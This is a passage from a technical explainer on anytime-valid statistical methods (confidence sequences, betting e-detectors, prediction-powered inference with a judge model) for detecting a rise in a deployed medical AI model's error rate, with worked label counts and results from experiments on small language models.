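A confidence sequence gives a bound for each day, and these bounds are probably all correct at once, whereas an ordinary bound is probably correct only on any given day. This makes the sequence anytime-valid, meaning that the hospital can stop whenever it likes, even because last week's figures looked alarming, and the stated error rate still holds. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that being right at all times is equivalent to being right at any stopping time, however it is chosen.

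The same paper contains the bound that both Podkopaev and Ramdas and Zhang and colleagues use after deployment, the *empirical Bernstein* confidence sequence. It takes the average loss so far and subtracts a margin that depends on how unpredictable the losses have been:

Lₜ = (1/t) Σ Zᵢ − u(Vₜ)/t, with Vₜ = Σ (Zᵢ − Ẑᵢ)²

Zᵢ is the observed loss at step i. Ẑᵢ is a prediction of that loss from earlier steps, usually just the average so far. The function u grows slightly faster than a square root, which is fast enough that chance fluctuations will probably never outrun it. For one-sided bounds with δ₁ = 2.5%, Howard and colleagues give a version that fits on one line, valid once V is at least 1:

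u(V) = 1.7 √( V (ln ln 2V + 3.8) ) + 3.4 ln ln 2V + 13

Since V grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels, the margin u(V)/t shrinks at close to the usual rate of 1/√t. The margin is smaller for an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time than for one that is wrong 20% of the time, because the losses vary less. Better predictions also narrow it, so a hospital that knows its weekend questions are harder can account for that in its predictions Ẑᵢ.

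After release, the risk may drift, so Podkopaev and Ramdas need the empirical Bernstein bound, which doesn't require the risk to stay constant. For the nominal risk, they can instead use a bound based on betting, which is tighter for small samples but assumes that every observation has the same expected loss.

A bound that stays valid no matter when the analyst looks has a wider margin. Howard and colleagues found that the margin of their best confidence sequence stayed below twice the ordinary margin as the sample grew 100,000-fold. Every such bound is tightest around some sample size, which the analyst has to choose. The choice need not be very accurate. One common version, used at a sample 100 times larger than intended, is only about 20% wider relative to √V than at its best.

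### How many labels the medical assistant needs

Suppose the assistant's error rate is already 29% when monitoring begins, and the hospital splits a 5% false-alarm budget equally. The hospital has 5,000 labelled answers from before release, 20% of them wrong. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 40 / 10,000), or 1.9 percentage points, so the alarm line is 20 + 1.9 + 5 = 26.9%.

After 1,000 new labels, about 290 answers are wrong and V is about 1,000 × 0.29 × 0.71, or 206. The margin is 7.7 points, so the lower bound is only 21.3%. The lower bound rises to 26.0% after 5,000 labels and reaches the alarm threshold after about 10,000.

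Much of this delay comes from the formula for u, which is convenient but loose. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate delay for a sharper bound, a straight line in V:

delay ≈ ln(1/δ₁) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

Here Δ is the distance from the true risk to the alarm line, v is the variance of one label, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The best λ depends on the size of the shift, which the hospital doesn't know beforehand, so the figures in the last column below are optimistic. If the hospital solved for the bound numerically, the result would probably fall between the two columns.

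| Labels before release | Alarm line | Labels to alarm, one-line formula | Labels to alarm, bound tuned to this shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.3% | never, except by luck | never, except by luck |
| 2,000 | 28.0% | 43,000 | 17,000 |
| 5,000 | 26.9% | 10,000 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 6,400 | 2,400 |
| Nominal risk known exactly | 25.0% | 3,000 | 1,100 |

The test set in the first row, with a thousand labelled answers, is too small. It puts the alarm line above the error rate that the hospital wants to detect, and no amount of labelling after release can make up for that.

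The margin is wide partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a bound that adapts to the actual variance needed a margin of only about 2.5 points with 1,000 labels. The same margin here would put the alarm threshold at 27.5%, and raising the alarm would take 18,500 labels by the one-line formula or 7,100 with the tuned bound.

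The method also allows the hospital to drop the comparison and set 25% as an absolute limit, which gives the figures in the last row. The alarm then means that the assistant errs more than 25% of the time, whether or not it ever did better. Many hospitals may find this more useful to know. But at the four minutes per answer that Bologna and colleagues measured, a physician would need about 200 hours to produce 3,000 labels.

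### A good record delays the alarm

These figures assume that the shift was there from the start. After a healthy period the early steps hold the running risk down, and a short formula gives the delay. Let the risk equal R₀ for T steps and then rise by d. At a later step t the running risk is

R̄ₜ = R₀ + d (t − T)/t

and it exceeds R₀ + ε only after step

t = T × d / (d − ε)

For the medical assistant, d is 0.09 and ε is 0.05. After 1,000 healthy steps, the running risk crosses the limit at step 1,000 × 0.09/0.04 = 2,250. By then, the assistant has been giving too many wrong answers for 1,250 steps. This delay is proportional to T, so after 10,000 healthy steps it would be 12,500 steps.

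Small shifts take the longest to detect. The crossing would come at step 6,000 if the error rate rose only to 26%, but at step 1,200 if it rose to 50%.

Sampling error adds to the delay. With 5,000 labels from before release and one label per step, the one-line formula gives an alarm about 16,000 labels after the shift, compared with 10,000 when there was no healthy period. The delay grows with the length of the healthy period, during which the assistant was still serving its users well.

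Zhang and colleagues accept this because they want to detect persistent degradation. Feng and colleagues describe a different aim for monitoring, to minimise people's exposure to a faulty model. On that view, last year's good answers are no reason to delay an alarm, because they don't protect a patient who asks a question today.

### Restarts and windows

The simplest remedy is to start again every month with an empty record. Old answers then can't dilute new ones for more than a month, but every restart is another chance of a false alarm. If each month has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and the months are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is up to 46%. If the hospital instead divides a 5% yearly limit among the twelve months, each month's monitor needs considerably more evidence to raise an alarm. At 20 labels a day, a month also provides only 600, fewer than even the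 tuned bound needs, so the same shift could go undetected month after month.

Feng and colleagues consider guarantees that cover only a stated period, which makes the problem less severe. A hospital that will review the whole system after a year could limit the probability of a false alarm during that year, and wouldn't need a guarantee that lasts indefinitely.

A sliding window, which keeps only the latest labels, avoids the arbitrary monthly boundary, but its length is hard to choose. In a window of 300 labels, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so a true rate of 29% is only one and a half standard errors above 25%. A window of several thousand labels could detect the shift clearly, but it would take much longer to fill with new answers. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the best length depends on the size of the change, but nobody knows that size in advance.

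### Betting against the current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, drop the running average from the null hypothesis. They instead hypothesize that the risk is at or below a fixed limit at every step, so a single step above the limit counts as a violation. They measure the evidence against this hypothesis as the winnings of an imaginary gambler.

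The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every label that the assistant errs more often than the limit allows. With a limit of 25% and a bet of size b, the wealth after t labels is

Mₜ = Π (1 + b (Zᵢ − 0.25))

where Π means that the terms for all the labels are multiplied together. If b is 0.2, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a right one multiplies it by 0.95. At an error rate of exactly 25% the game is fair: 0.25 × 1.15 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 1. Below 25% the gambler loses on average.

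If a game is fair or unfavorable to the gambler, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1-in-40 chance of ever reaching 40, because otherwise the expected wealth would exceed 1. By this result, called Ville's inequality, an alarm raised when the wealth reaches 40 has a false-alarm probability of at most 2.5%, however long the game lasts. The wealth is an e-process, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. Confidence sequences also rely on Ville's inequality.

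At a 29% error rate, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.29 ln 1.15 + 0.71 ln 0.95, or about 0.0041, per label. Since ln 40 is about 3.7, the alarm comes after roughly 900 labels if the shift is there from the start.

Unfortunately, labels from before the shift also delay this method's alarm. While the assistant errs 20% of the time, the log of the wealth falls by 0.013 per label. After 1,000 such labels, the gambler has about two millionths of the original stake and must win back the loss before the alarm can sound, which takes about 4,100 labels in total. Timans and colleagues' analysis confirms that the worst-case delay grows with the time before the shift.

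In practice they adjust the bet to the data and set it to zero while the average of past losses is below the limit. This protects the wealth during the healthy period. But if the average covers the whole history, betting can't resume until the average passes the 25% limit, which after 1,000 healthy steps again happens at step 2,250.

They therefore also use only recent data, in one experiment the last 50 steps. This preserves the guarantee if the window affects only the size of each bet, because the gambler may use past labels in any way to set it. A window that also erases old losses lets the gambler start over repeatedly, which makes false alarms more likely. The safe version still has a drawback, because an assistant with a 20% error rate will by chance show more than 25% errors in about a fifth of 50-label windows, and the gambler then makes bets that lose on average.

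In their experiments on image recognition, the betting monitor had shorter delays than the other methods with a false-alarm guarantee. The running average raised too many false alarms, but it was a plain sample average with no confidence bound, so this result doesn't count against Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

### A new bet at every step

Shin and colleagues remove the dependence on the past by having a new gambler join the game at every step, with a new stake of 1. Earlier gamblers may have lost nearly everything during the healthy period, but one of them always joined just as the shift began. The monitor adds up everybody's wealth, which takes one line of arithmetic per label:

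Mₜ = Fₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0

Fₜ is the factor for the latest label, here 1.15 or 0.95. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level, such as 10,000. Shin and colleagues call this kind of process an *e-detector*.

Its guarantee is of a different kind. If the assistant stays within the limit, each gambler's expected wealth is at most 1, so the expected total is at most the number of steps so far. It follows that the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 steps. A false alarm will probably happen eventually, but at 20 labels a day the average wait is at least 500 days. In return, the average delay after a shift has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the healthy period:

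average delay ≤ ln(10,000)/g + s²/g² + 1

where g and s² are the mean and variance of ln F after the shift. For a rise to 29% the limit is about 2,700 labels.

A compromise keeps the original guarantee on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Each later gambler starts with a smaller stake, so that all the stakes add up to at most 1. Later gamblers therefore need longer to reach the alarm level, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the length of the healthy period. The table compares the methods for the medical assistant with a fixed limit of 25%, a bet of 0.2 and, for the compromise, stakes that shrink as 1/i². The figures are rough averages, except for the limit in the last row.

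| Method | Labels from shift to alarm: no healthy period | After 1,000 healthy labels | After 10,000 healthy labels | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running risk, one-line formula | 3,000 | 5,400 | 21,000 | at most 2.5% ever |
| One gambler, fixed bet | 900 | 4,100 | 33,000 | at most 2.5% ever |
| New gamblers, shrinking stakes | 1,000 | 4,400 | 5,500 | at most 2.5% ever |
| New gamblers, equal stakes | at most 2,700 | at most 2,700 | at most 2,700 | 10,000 labels apart or more, on average |

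A bet of 0.2 is nearly ideal for a rise to 29%, so the first column makes the three betting methods look better than they generally are. The change from left to right is more informative. If the hospital expects to run the assistant for years and can accept an occasional false alarm, starting a new bet at every step looks like the better choice. Tracking the running risk suits a trial of a few months, or a contract that promises a certain average quality.

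If the hospital doesn't know which bet to use, it can run several detectors with different bets and average their totals. Averaging keeps the guarantee, but taking the highest total generally would not. Shin and colleagues tried this averaging method on eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, setting it so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

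Other detectors do not need a fixed limit. The method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* computes one confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest, and signals a change when the two no longer overlap. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. Such a detector could help a hospital that never measured a nominal risk, but because it responds to any change, it will also raise alarms for harmless ones.

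Podkopaev and Ramdas showed another weakness in conformal test martingales, which test whether a stream of data stays stable. These tests missed a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 points when it was present from the first step, because nothing changed afterwards. They also produced similar curves for slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift.

All of these methods are slow here partly because they track the overall average. Feng and colleagues note that averages are easy to interpret but slow to react, and that separate limits for subgroups are more sensitive. In the medical example, the whole problem is in one field, which has a 50% error rate. A gambler who bet only on that field, and staked more on each label, would need about 26 labels from it, or about 90 from the traffic as a whole. If the hospital watched 20 fields at once and divided the 2.5% among them, it would need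 about 46 labels from the weak field. But the hospital would have to define the fields before the problem starts, and one of them would have to match where the errors occur.

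## Combining a few human labels with a predictor's judgements

A judge can grade all of the assistant's 1,000 daily answers, while the hospital's physicians might manage 20. The judge's average is precise but may be wrong, because if the judge is lenient, the average will be too high however many answers it grades. The physicians' average is right in expectation, but so noisy that the alarms in the medical example mostly need a thousand labels or more. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by taking the judge's average over many answers and using the few labels only to measure how far off the judge is.

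### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose physicians label 200 randomly chosen answers over ten days. The judge grades the same 200 and another 3,000 that no physician sees, and it marks 22% of the 3,000 as wrong. Among the 200, the physicians find 30% wrong and the judge 23%, so the judge's figure is 7 points too low. The hospital adds the 7 points to the 22% and gets an estimated error rate of 29%.

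In symbols, with n labelled answers and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ g(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Zᵢ − g(xᵢ))

where Zᵢ is the loss according to the physician, g(xᵢ) is the judge's guess at the same loss, and x̃ⱼ is an unlabelled conversation.

Adding the same numbers in a different order gives 30% + (22% − 23%) = 29%. This version starts from the physicians' 30% and adjusts it down a little. The judge found slightly more errors in the labelled sample than in the rest of the traffic, so the sample probably had more errors by chance, and the adjustment partly corrects for that. A biased judge can therefore still be useful, as long as it gives higher losses to worse answers on average.

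Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. The new part is that the predictor can be any machine-learning model, including one whose workings nobody understands.

In Zhang and colleagues' version, the predictor answers the user's question itself instead of grading the assistant's answer, and software records a loss of 1 if the two answers differ. When answers are simply right or wrong, the assistant can't serve as its own predictor, because it would always agree with itself, every g would be 0, and the formula would reduce to the average of the labels. Zhang and colleagues also try a squared loss that uses the model's confidence in each possible answer, and with that loss a model can serve as its own predictor.

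### Why the judge's bias cancels

Let m be the judge's expected verdict on a conversation from the current traffic, and R the true risk. The average over unlabelled conversations has expectation m. The average gap on the labelled ones has expectation R − m. Therefore

E[R̂] = m + (R − m) = R

The argument doesn't depend on how good the judge is. If the judge approves every answer, both of its averages are 0, and the hospital's estimate is just the physicians' average. If the judge decides at random, the estimate is noisier but still correct on average.

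The proof requires m to be the same number in both places, so the labelled and unlabelled conversations must come from the same current traffic. Suppose the judge is accurate on average for the old questions but also reports a 20% error rate in the new field, where the true rate is 50%. If the physicians label last month's conversations, from before the new field appeared, they find no average gap between the judge's error rate and their own. The corrected estimate for this month then stays at the judge's average of 20%, and the hospital misses the increase in errors. If they label this month's conversations instead, the average gap is 0.3 × 30 = 9 points and the corrected estimate is 29%.

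The simplest safeguard is to pick the conversations for labelling at random from each day's traffic. The hospital must also use the same judge, with the same instructions, on the labelled and unlabelled conversations. It must not train the judge on the labels used to measure its error, because a model usually makes fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones.

### How much weight the judge deserves

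A correct average is little use if it is too noisy. The judge's verdicts on the labelled answers enter the formula with a minus sign, and if they have little to do with the physicians' verdicts they only add variance. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the judge's part by a weight η:

R̂(η) = average label + η × (judge's average on unlabelled − judge's average on labelled)

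A weight of 0 removes the judge from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The bracket has expectation 0, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. *PPI++* and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) both write the weight as λ. The second paper uses the same formula to evaluate models with fewer human annotations.

The variance of the estimate is

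v(η) = σ_Z²/n + η² σ_g² (1/n + 1/N) − 2η Cov(Z, g)/n

where σ_Z² and σ_g² are the variances of a single label and a single verdict. The second term is the noise that the judge adds and the third is the noise that it removes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the variance that goes with it:

η* = Cov(Z, g) / ( (1 + n/N) σ_g² )

v(η*) = (σ_Z²/n) × ( 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the physicians' labels and the judge's verdicts.

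After the shift, the medical assistant has an error rate of 29%. Suppose the judge also marks 29% of conversations as errors, and that at each step the hospital has one label and 15 unlabelled conversations, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A single label and a single verdict each have variance 0.29 × 0.71, or 0.206. If the correlation between labels and verdicts is 0.6, the best weight for the verdicts is 0.6/(1 + 1/15) = 0.56. The variance of the estimate is then 66% of what it would be with the label alone, so each label is worth about 1.5 labels without the judge.

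| Correlation | Judge agrees with physician on | Best weight | Worth of one label at best weight | Worth of one label at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71% of answers | 0.28 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 0.56 | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 0.75 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 0.84 | 4.16 | 3.75 |

At a correlation of 0.3, giving the judge full weight loses the hospital a third of the value of its labels, so it would do better to ignore the judge. Full weight helps only when the correlation is above 0.53.

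The figures in the agreement column can be misleading. Because 71% of the answers are right, a judge that approved everything would agree with the physicians 71% of the time while catching none of the wrong answers. A judge with 84% agreement catches 72% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 12% of the right ones.

A judge's leniency doesn't increase the variance of the estimate if its correlation with the human labels stays the same. If the judge reported an error rate of 20% instead of 29% but still had a correlation of 0.6, the best weight would rise to 0.64 and the variance would not change. Adding more unlabelled conversations doesn't help much. Even with an unlimited supply, each human label would be worth 1.56 labels used without the judge, compared with 1.51 now.

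### Estimating the weight from the same few labels

The hospital doesn't know the correlation and has to estimate it from labels, which are exactly what it lacks. *PPI++* says that its intervals always improve on those from labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is true only in the limit of very many labels. With few labels, the error in the estimated weight can cost more than the judge contributes. For normally distributed data with a very large unlabelled sample, the judge helps only if

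|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

A judge with a correlation of 0.3 therefore needs at least 14 labels before it helps, and one with a correlation of 0.1 needs 103. Right-or-wrong labels aren't normally distributed, and the exact condition for them is more complicated, but Mani and colleagues consider the simple formula a reasonable rule of thumb.

A more serious problem arises when the hospital uses the same labels to set the weight and to compute the estimate. The estimate is then generally biased, and the usual formula makes its margin too small. The formula treats the weight as fixed in advance, so it always gives a smaller variance than for labels alone, even when the judge is useless and the true variance is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data, using predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20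 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone.

Their remedy is to split the labels in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two results. This removes the bias, but each weight comes from half as many labels. Even with AlphaFold's good predictions, the split version beat plain averaging only with about 20 or more labels. A monitor can avoid the bias more easily by using yesterday's labels to set today's weight.

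### Building the monitor

Zhang and colleagues use the weighted estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule and call the result *prediction-powered risk monitoring*. The rule is unchanged, but the bounds on the nominal risk and the running risk both use the judge.

For the nominal risk, the monitor needs labelled and unlabelled conversations from before release. It divides the unlabelled ones into as many equal blocks as there are labels and pairs each label with one block:

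zᵢ = Zᵢ + η₀ × (judge's average on block i − judge's verdict on labelled answer i)

Each zᵢ has expectation R₀, and the values are independent, so any standard bound for an average applies to them. This technique comes from *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024). The original method computed separate bounds for the judge's average and its correction and had to divide the permitted error between them, which pairing makes unnecessary.

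The choice of bound matters more than it did with labels alone. A loss lies between 0 and 1, but zᵢ at full weight can lie between −1 and 2. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the width of this range, so for 5,000 labels it would triple from 1.9 points to 5.8, and the alarm line would be above the 29% that the hospital wants to detect. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a betting bound, which adapts to the actual variance. Its margin is roughly 1.5 points for 5,000 labels alone and 1.25 points with a judge at a correlation of 0.6 and the best weight. To get the 1.25-point margin, the hospital would need 75,000 unlabelled conversations from a period it considers normal, perhaps a pilot. It would also have to fix the weight η₀ beforehand or set it on separate data. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1.

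Einbinder and colleagues give another bound for right-or-wrong losses, which keeps the narrow range. It adds the share of answers the judge flags to the share it wrongly approves, without subtracting the share it wrongly flags. This worked best in their image experiment when labels were few, because their predictor was designed never to flag an answer wrongly. A medical judge does flag some answers wrongly, and with a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.6, these make up 6.4% of all answers. The bound therefore could not fall below 26.4% even with unlimited data, and the alarm line would be at 31.4% or higher.

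After release, the monitor computes one weighted estimate R̂ₜ(ηₜ) at every step and averages these to estimate the running risk. A single estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a real error rate. For example, if the judge flags the one labelled answer, the physician finds it right, and the judge approves all 15 others, the estimated error rate at a weight of 0.56 is −56%. This does no harm because only the average over many steps has to be a plausible error rate.

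The lower bound uses the same empirical Bernstein confidence sequence as before, which requires values between 0 and 1. The monitor therefore rescales each estimate first:

(R̂ₜ + η_max) / (1 + 2η_max)

where η_max is the largest weight that the hospital allows.

The weight for each step comes only from the labels and verdicts of earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues use a window of the last 60 steps, or 60 labels at one label per step. By the rule of thumb above, that is enough for any judge with a correlation over about 0.13. They found that shorter windows suit abrupt changes and longer ones suit gradual changes, but that the exact length makes little difference.

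The proof requires the weight to be chosen using only past data. Suppose a hospital looked at each day's data first, then chose a weight of 1 when the judge's adjustment raised the estimate and 0 when it lowered it. With one label and 15 unlabelled conversations per step, this would inflate the estimated error rate by 0.71 × 0.29, or about 21 percentage points. A weight chosen from earlier steps doesn't depend on random variation in today's data, so each estimate keeps the right expected value.

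The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ₀ + δ₁, a guarantee of the same form as for labels alone. It holds for any judge and for any change in the questions from one step to the next. The judge can also change between steps, because each step's labels correct that step's verdicts. A bad judge can, however, delay the alarm.

A step without labels has no correction, so the guarantee requires at least one label per step. The hospital can usually arrange this by choosing longer steps. With 20 labels and 1,000 questions a day, a step of 50 questions contains one label. When this is impossible, Zhang and colleagues sketch a version that uses the label-free bound of Schirmer and colleagues at the unlabelled steps, which brings back the assumption about false flags.

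### The price of a wider range

Using the predictor's judgements reduces variance as much as having 1.5 times as many labels would, but the alarm doesn't come 1.5 times as fast. A bound that holds for every possible distribution must allow for rare extreme values, and the weighted estimate has a range of width 1 + 2η, compared with 1 for a plain loss.

Zhang and colleagues work out the effect for a shift that is present from the start. With Δ for the distance from the true risk to the alarm line, the approximate delay is

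delay ≈ ln(1/δ₁) / ( λΔ/(1 + 2η) − ψ(λ) v(η)/(1 + 2η)² )

This is the earlier delay formula with the distance divided by the width of the range and the variance divided by the square of that width. The table applies it to the medical assistant with a fixed limit of 25%, an error rate of 29% and δ₁ = 2.5%. Each figure uses the best λ for its case.

| Correlation | Weight | Labels to alarm if the range did not matter | Labels to alarm with the wider range |
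|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0 | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 990 | 1,060 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1,510 | 1,750 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 750 | 880 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 940 | 1,180 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 500 | 670 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 560 | 790 |

At a correlation of 0.6 and the best weight, the judge saves 190 labels, or nearly 13 hours of a physician's time. At full weight, the wider range more than cancels the gain, so the monitor is slower than one without a judge. At a correlation of 0.3, even the best weight gains almost nothing.

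The size of the shift matters too, and the judge helps most with small shifts, which the hospital would otherwise wait longest to detect. For very small shifts, the range drops out of the formula and the delay depends only on the variance. If the error rate rose to 26%, a judge with a correlation of 0.6 would cut the delay from about 14,700 labels to 10,400, which is most of the reduction expected from the lower variance. If the error rate rose to 50%, the judge would lengthen the delay from about 48 labels to 57. The approximation is crude for so few labels, but a longer delay makes sense because such a large rise is obvious from the labels alone, and the judge mainly adds the possibility of extreme values.

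Poor choices of two settings, η_max and λ, can waste the gain. η_max is the largest weight the monitor permits, and raising it lengthens the delay even if the monitor uses a smaller weight. If the hospital allows weights up to 1 but the monitor settles at 0.56, the delay is about 980 labels instead of 880. The best λ rises from 0.16 to 0.38 because the rescaling brings the alarm line closer to the true risk. A hospital that kept the old λ would wait about 1,400 labels and might wrongly blame the judge. Zhang and colleagues' monitor averages over many values of λ, so a poor choice matters less.

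With a nominal risk estimated from 5,000 labels, the delay was 3,700 labels under the tuned bound. Replacing Hoeffding's margin with the betting margin reduces it to about 2,700 without a judge. Using the judge before and after release reduces it to about 1,700. A better bound for the baseline therefore shortens the delay about as much as the judge does, and it takes only a few lines of code.

The judge cannot shorten the delay that a good past record causes before the running risk crosses the threshold. By improving the estimate of that risk, it can only shorten the time needed to detect the crossing.

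### Betting with the judge's help

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) applies the same correction to the imaginary gambler. The gambler's wealth now changes with every conversation instead of only when a physician labels an answer, and the judge's verdicts replace most of the labels.

For each conversation the hospital first tosses a biased coin, which sends the answer to a physician with probability π. Without the judge, the gambler's wealth would be multiplied by e(Z) = 1 + b(Z − 0.25), where b is the bet. The new factor is

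F = e(g) + (ξ/π) × ( e(Z) − e(g) )

where ξ is 1 if the physician labels the answer and 0 otherwise. Most of the time ξ is 0 and the factor is simply e(g). When there is a label, the formula adds the judge's error, magnified by 1/π to make up for all the times when nobody checked. Because ξ/π has expectation 1, the two e(g) terms cancel on average and F has the same expectation as e(Z). A game that was fair or unfavourable with real labels therefore stays so. The coin also takes care of the condition on traffic, since labelled and unlabelled conversations can't differ systematically if chance alone separates them.

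Suppose the hospital labels one conversation in 16 and bets 0.05. If the judge flags an answer that isn't labelled, the wealth grows by 3.75%. If the judge flags an answer that a physician then finds right, the gambler loses 76% of the wealth. If the judge approves an answer that a physician then finds wrong, the wealth grows by 79%. With a bet above 0.066, flagging a right answer could make the wealth negative, which would break the guarantee. Csillag and colleagues therefore require the labelling probability π to be at least 1 − a/c, where a and c are the smallest and largest values of e. A bet of 0.2, as in the earlier examples, would require labels for at least 17% of conversations.

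This limit on bets has the same effect as the range penalty, and it also matters mainly for large shifts. For a jump to 50%, with the best bet, the alarm would come after about 26 labels without the judge and 33 with it. For the rise to 29%, the best bet is far below the limit, so the judge helps. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the number of labels needed from about 900 to 790.

The judge does better still if it gives a probability instead of a verdict. Of the answers this judge flags, 72% are wrong, as are 12% of those it approves. If the gambler uses these two numbers in place of 1 and 0, the delay falls to about 610 labels. Shrinking the verdicts towards the average like this has the same effect as choosing a weight below 1. The hospital would have to learn the two percentages from past labels. Csillag and colleagues allow this, because the judge, the bet and the labelling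 probability may all change during monitoring, provided each depends only on what happened before.

One experiment tested monitors on a model that identifies types of forest cover, with labels for 0.5% of the data. The labels were gradually corrupted to imitate drift. The prediction-powered monitor detected the change much sooner than one that used only the same labels. A third monitor, which treated the predictor's guesses as labels, was the fastest, but it raised the alarm before the risk had passed the limit.

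The two methods test different hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues track the running risk, while this betting test by Csillag and colleagues, like the test by Timans and colleagues, counts a single step above the limit as a violation. If the assistant errs 30% of the time during one week of an otherwise good year, an alarm is correct under the betting test but false under the running-risk test. A hospital that can tolerate a bad week should therefore not choose the betting test merely for its shorter delays.

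The betting version can also be used inside other methods, because Csillag and colleagues prove that prediction-powered e-values can replace ordinary ones in any procedure whose guarantee depends only on the e-values being valid. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses this result to run a separate process in each stratum, a part of the traffic such as one topic. The hospital could also use the judge in Shin and colleagues' e-detector. If a new gambler joins every 16 conversations, false alarms stay as rare as before, at least 10,000 labels apart on average. The judge's probabilities lower the upper limit on the average delay after a rise to 29% from about 2,700 labels to 1,850. This limit holds however long the assistant had been doing well before the rise.

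Some other anytime-valid methods with the same name would be a poor fit for monitoring. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that an earlier prediction-powered confidence sequence is asymptotic, so its error rate is exact only in the limit of many observations, and that it assumes independent data from one unchanging distribution. Such a method may suit a study of a fixed dataset, but a monitor is needed because the distribution may change.

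## Tests on language models under prompt shift and domain shift

The formulas above imply that a judge saves the hospital some of its labels, but rarely most of them. Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor on two small language models. One model began to receive harder questions, and the other began to receive questions from outside its field. They state the alarm times for the first test, in which the predictor shortened the wait for a correct alarm by 8% to 32%, depending on how good it was.

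### Harder questions from step 200

The first model tested was Qwen2-VL-2B, released in 2024. It has about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. It answered questions from five public benchmarks: MMLU, CMExam (Chinese medical exams), PubMedQA (biomedical research), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and Social-IQA (social situations). At each step the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 questions without. A second language model, serving as the predictor, answered those 15.

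From step 200, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions, chosen because another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered them wrongly. The running risk passed the limit at about step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 on average with Qwen2-VL-7B as the predictor, and at about step 530 with labels alone.

Each step uses one label, so the predictor saved 30 labels, or about two hours of work for a physician who spends four minutes on each. The saving is 6% of the time counted from the start of monitoring, and 12% counted from when the running risk crossed the limit. The second figure is fairer because any alarm before the crossing would have been false.

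Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with five predictors. They also compared a fixed weight of 1 on the predictor's judgements with the adaptive weight, which the monitor learns from the previous 60 steps. The last two columns are for the adaptive weight and assume the crossing is at about 280 and the alarm from labels alone is at about 530.

| Predictor | Alarm at step, fixed weight | Alarm at step, adaptive weight | Steps from crossing to alarm | Labels saved |
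|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels alone) | 530 | 530 | 250 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 | 229 | 21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 | 218 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 | 197 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 | 192 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 | 170 | 80 |

The weakest predictor saved only about two labels at full weight and 21 with the adaptive weight. The adaptive weight helped GPT-4.1 less, by 11 steps, since the best weight for a good predictor is close to 1 anyway. Replacing the weakest predictor with the strongest saved another 59 labels, so the choice of predictor mattered more than the choice of weight. The replacement also took little compute, since GPT-4.1 answered 16 questions at each of 450 steps, or 90 predictions for every label saved.

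A hospital may not be able to repeat this result, because GPT-4.1 is far more capable than the model it helped monitor. If the hospital's assistant already runs on one of the strongest models available, no judge will be that much more capable than the assistant. The row for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is only slightly larger than the monitored model, may be the better guide. But a judge that sees the relevant guideline or a reference answer can be more accurate than the assistant without being a better model.

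### A large shift that still took 170 steps to catch

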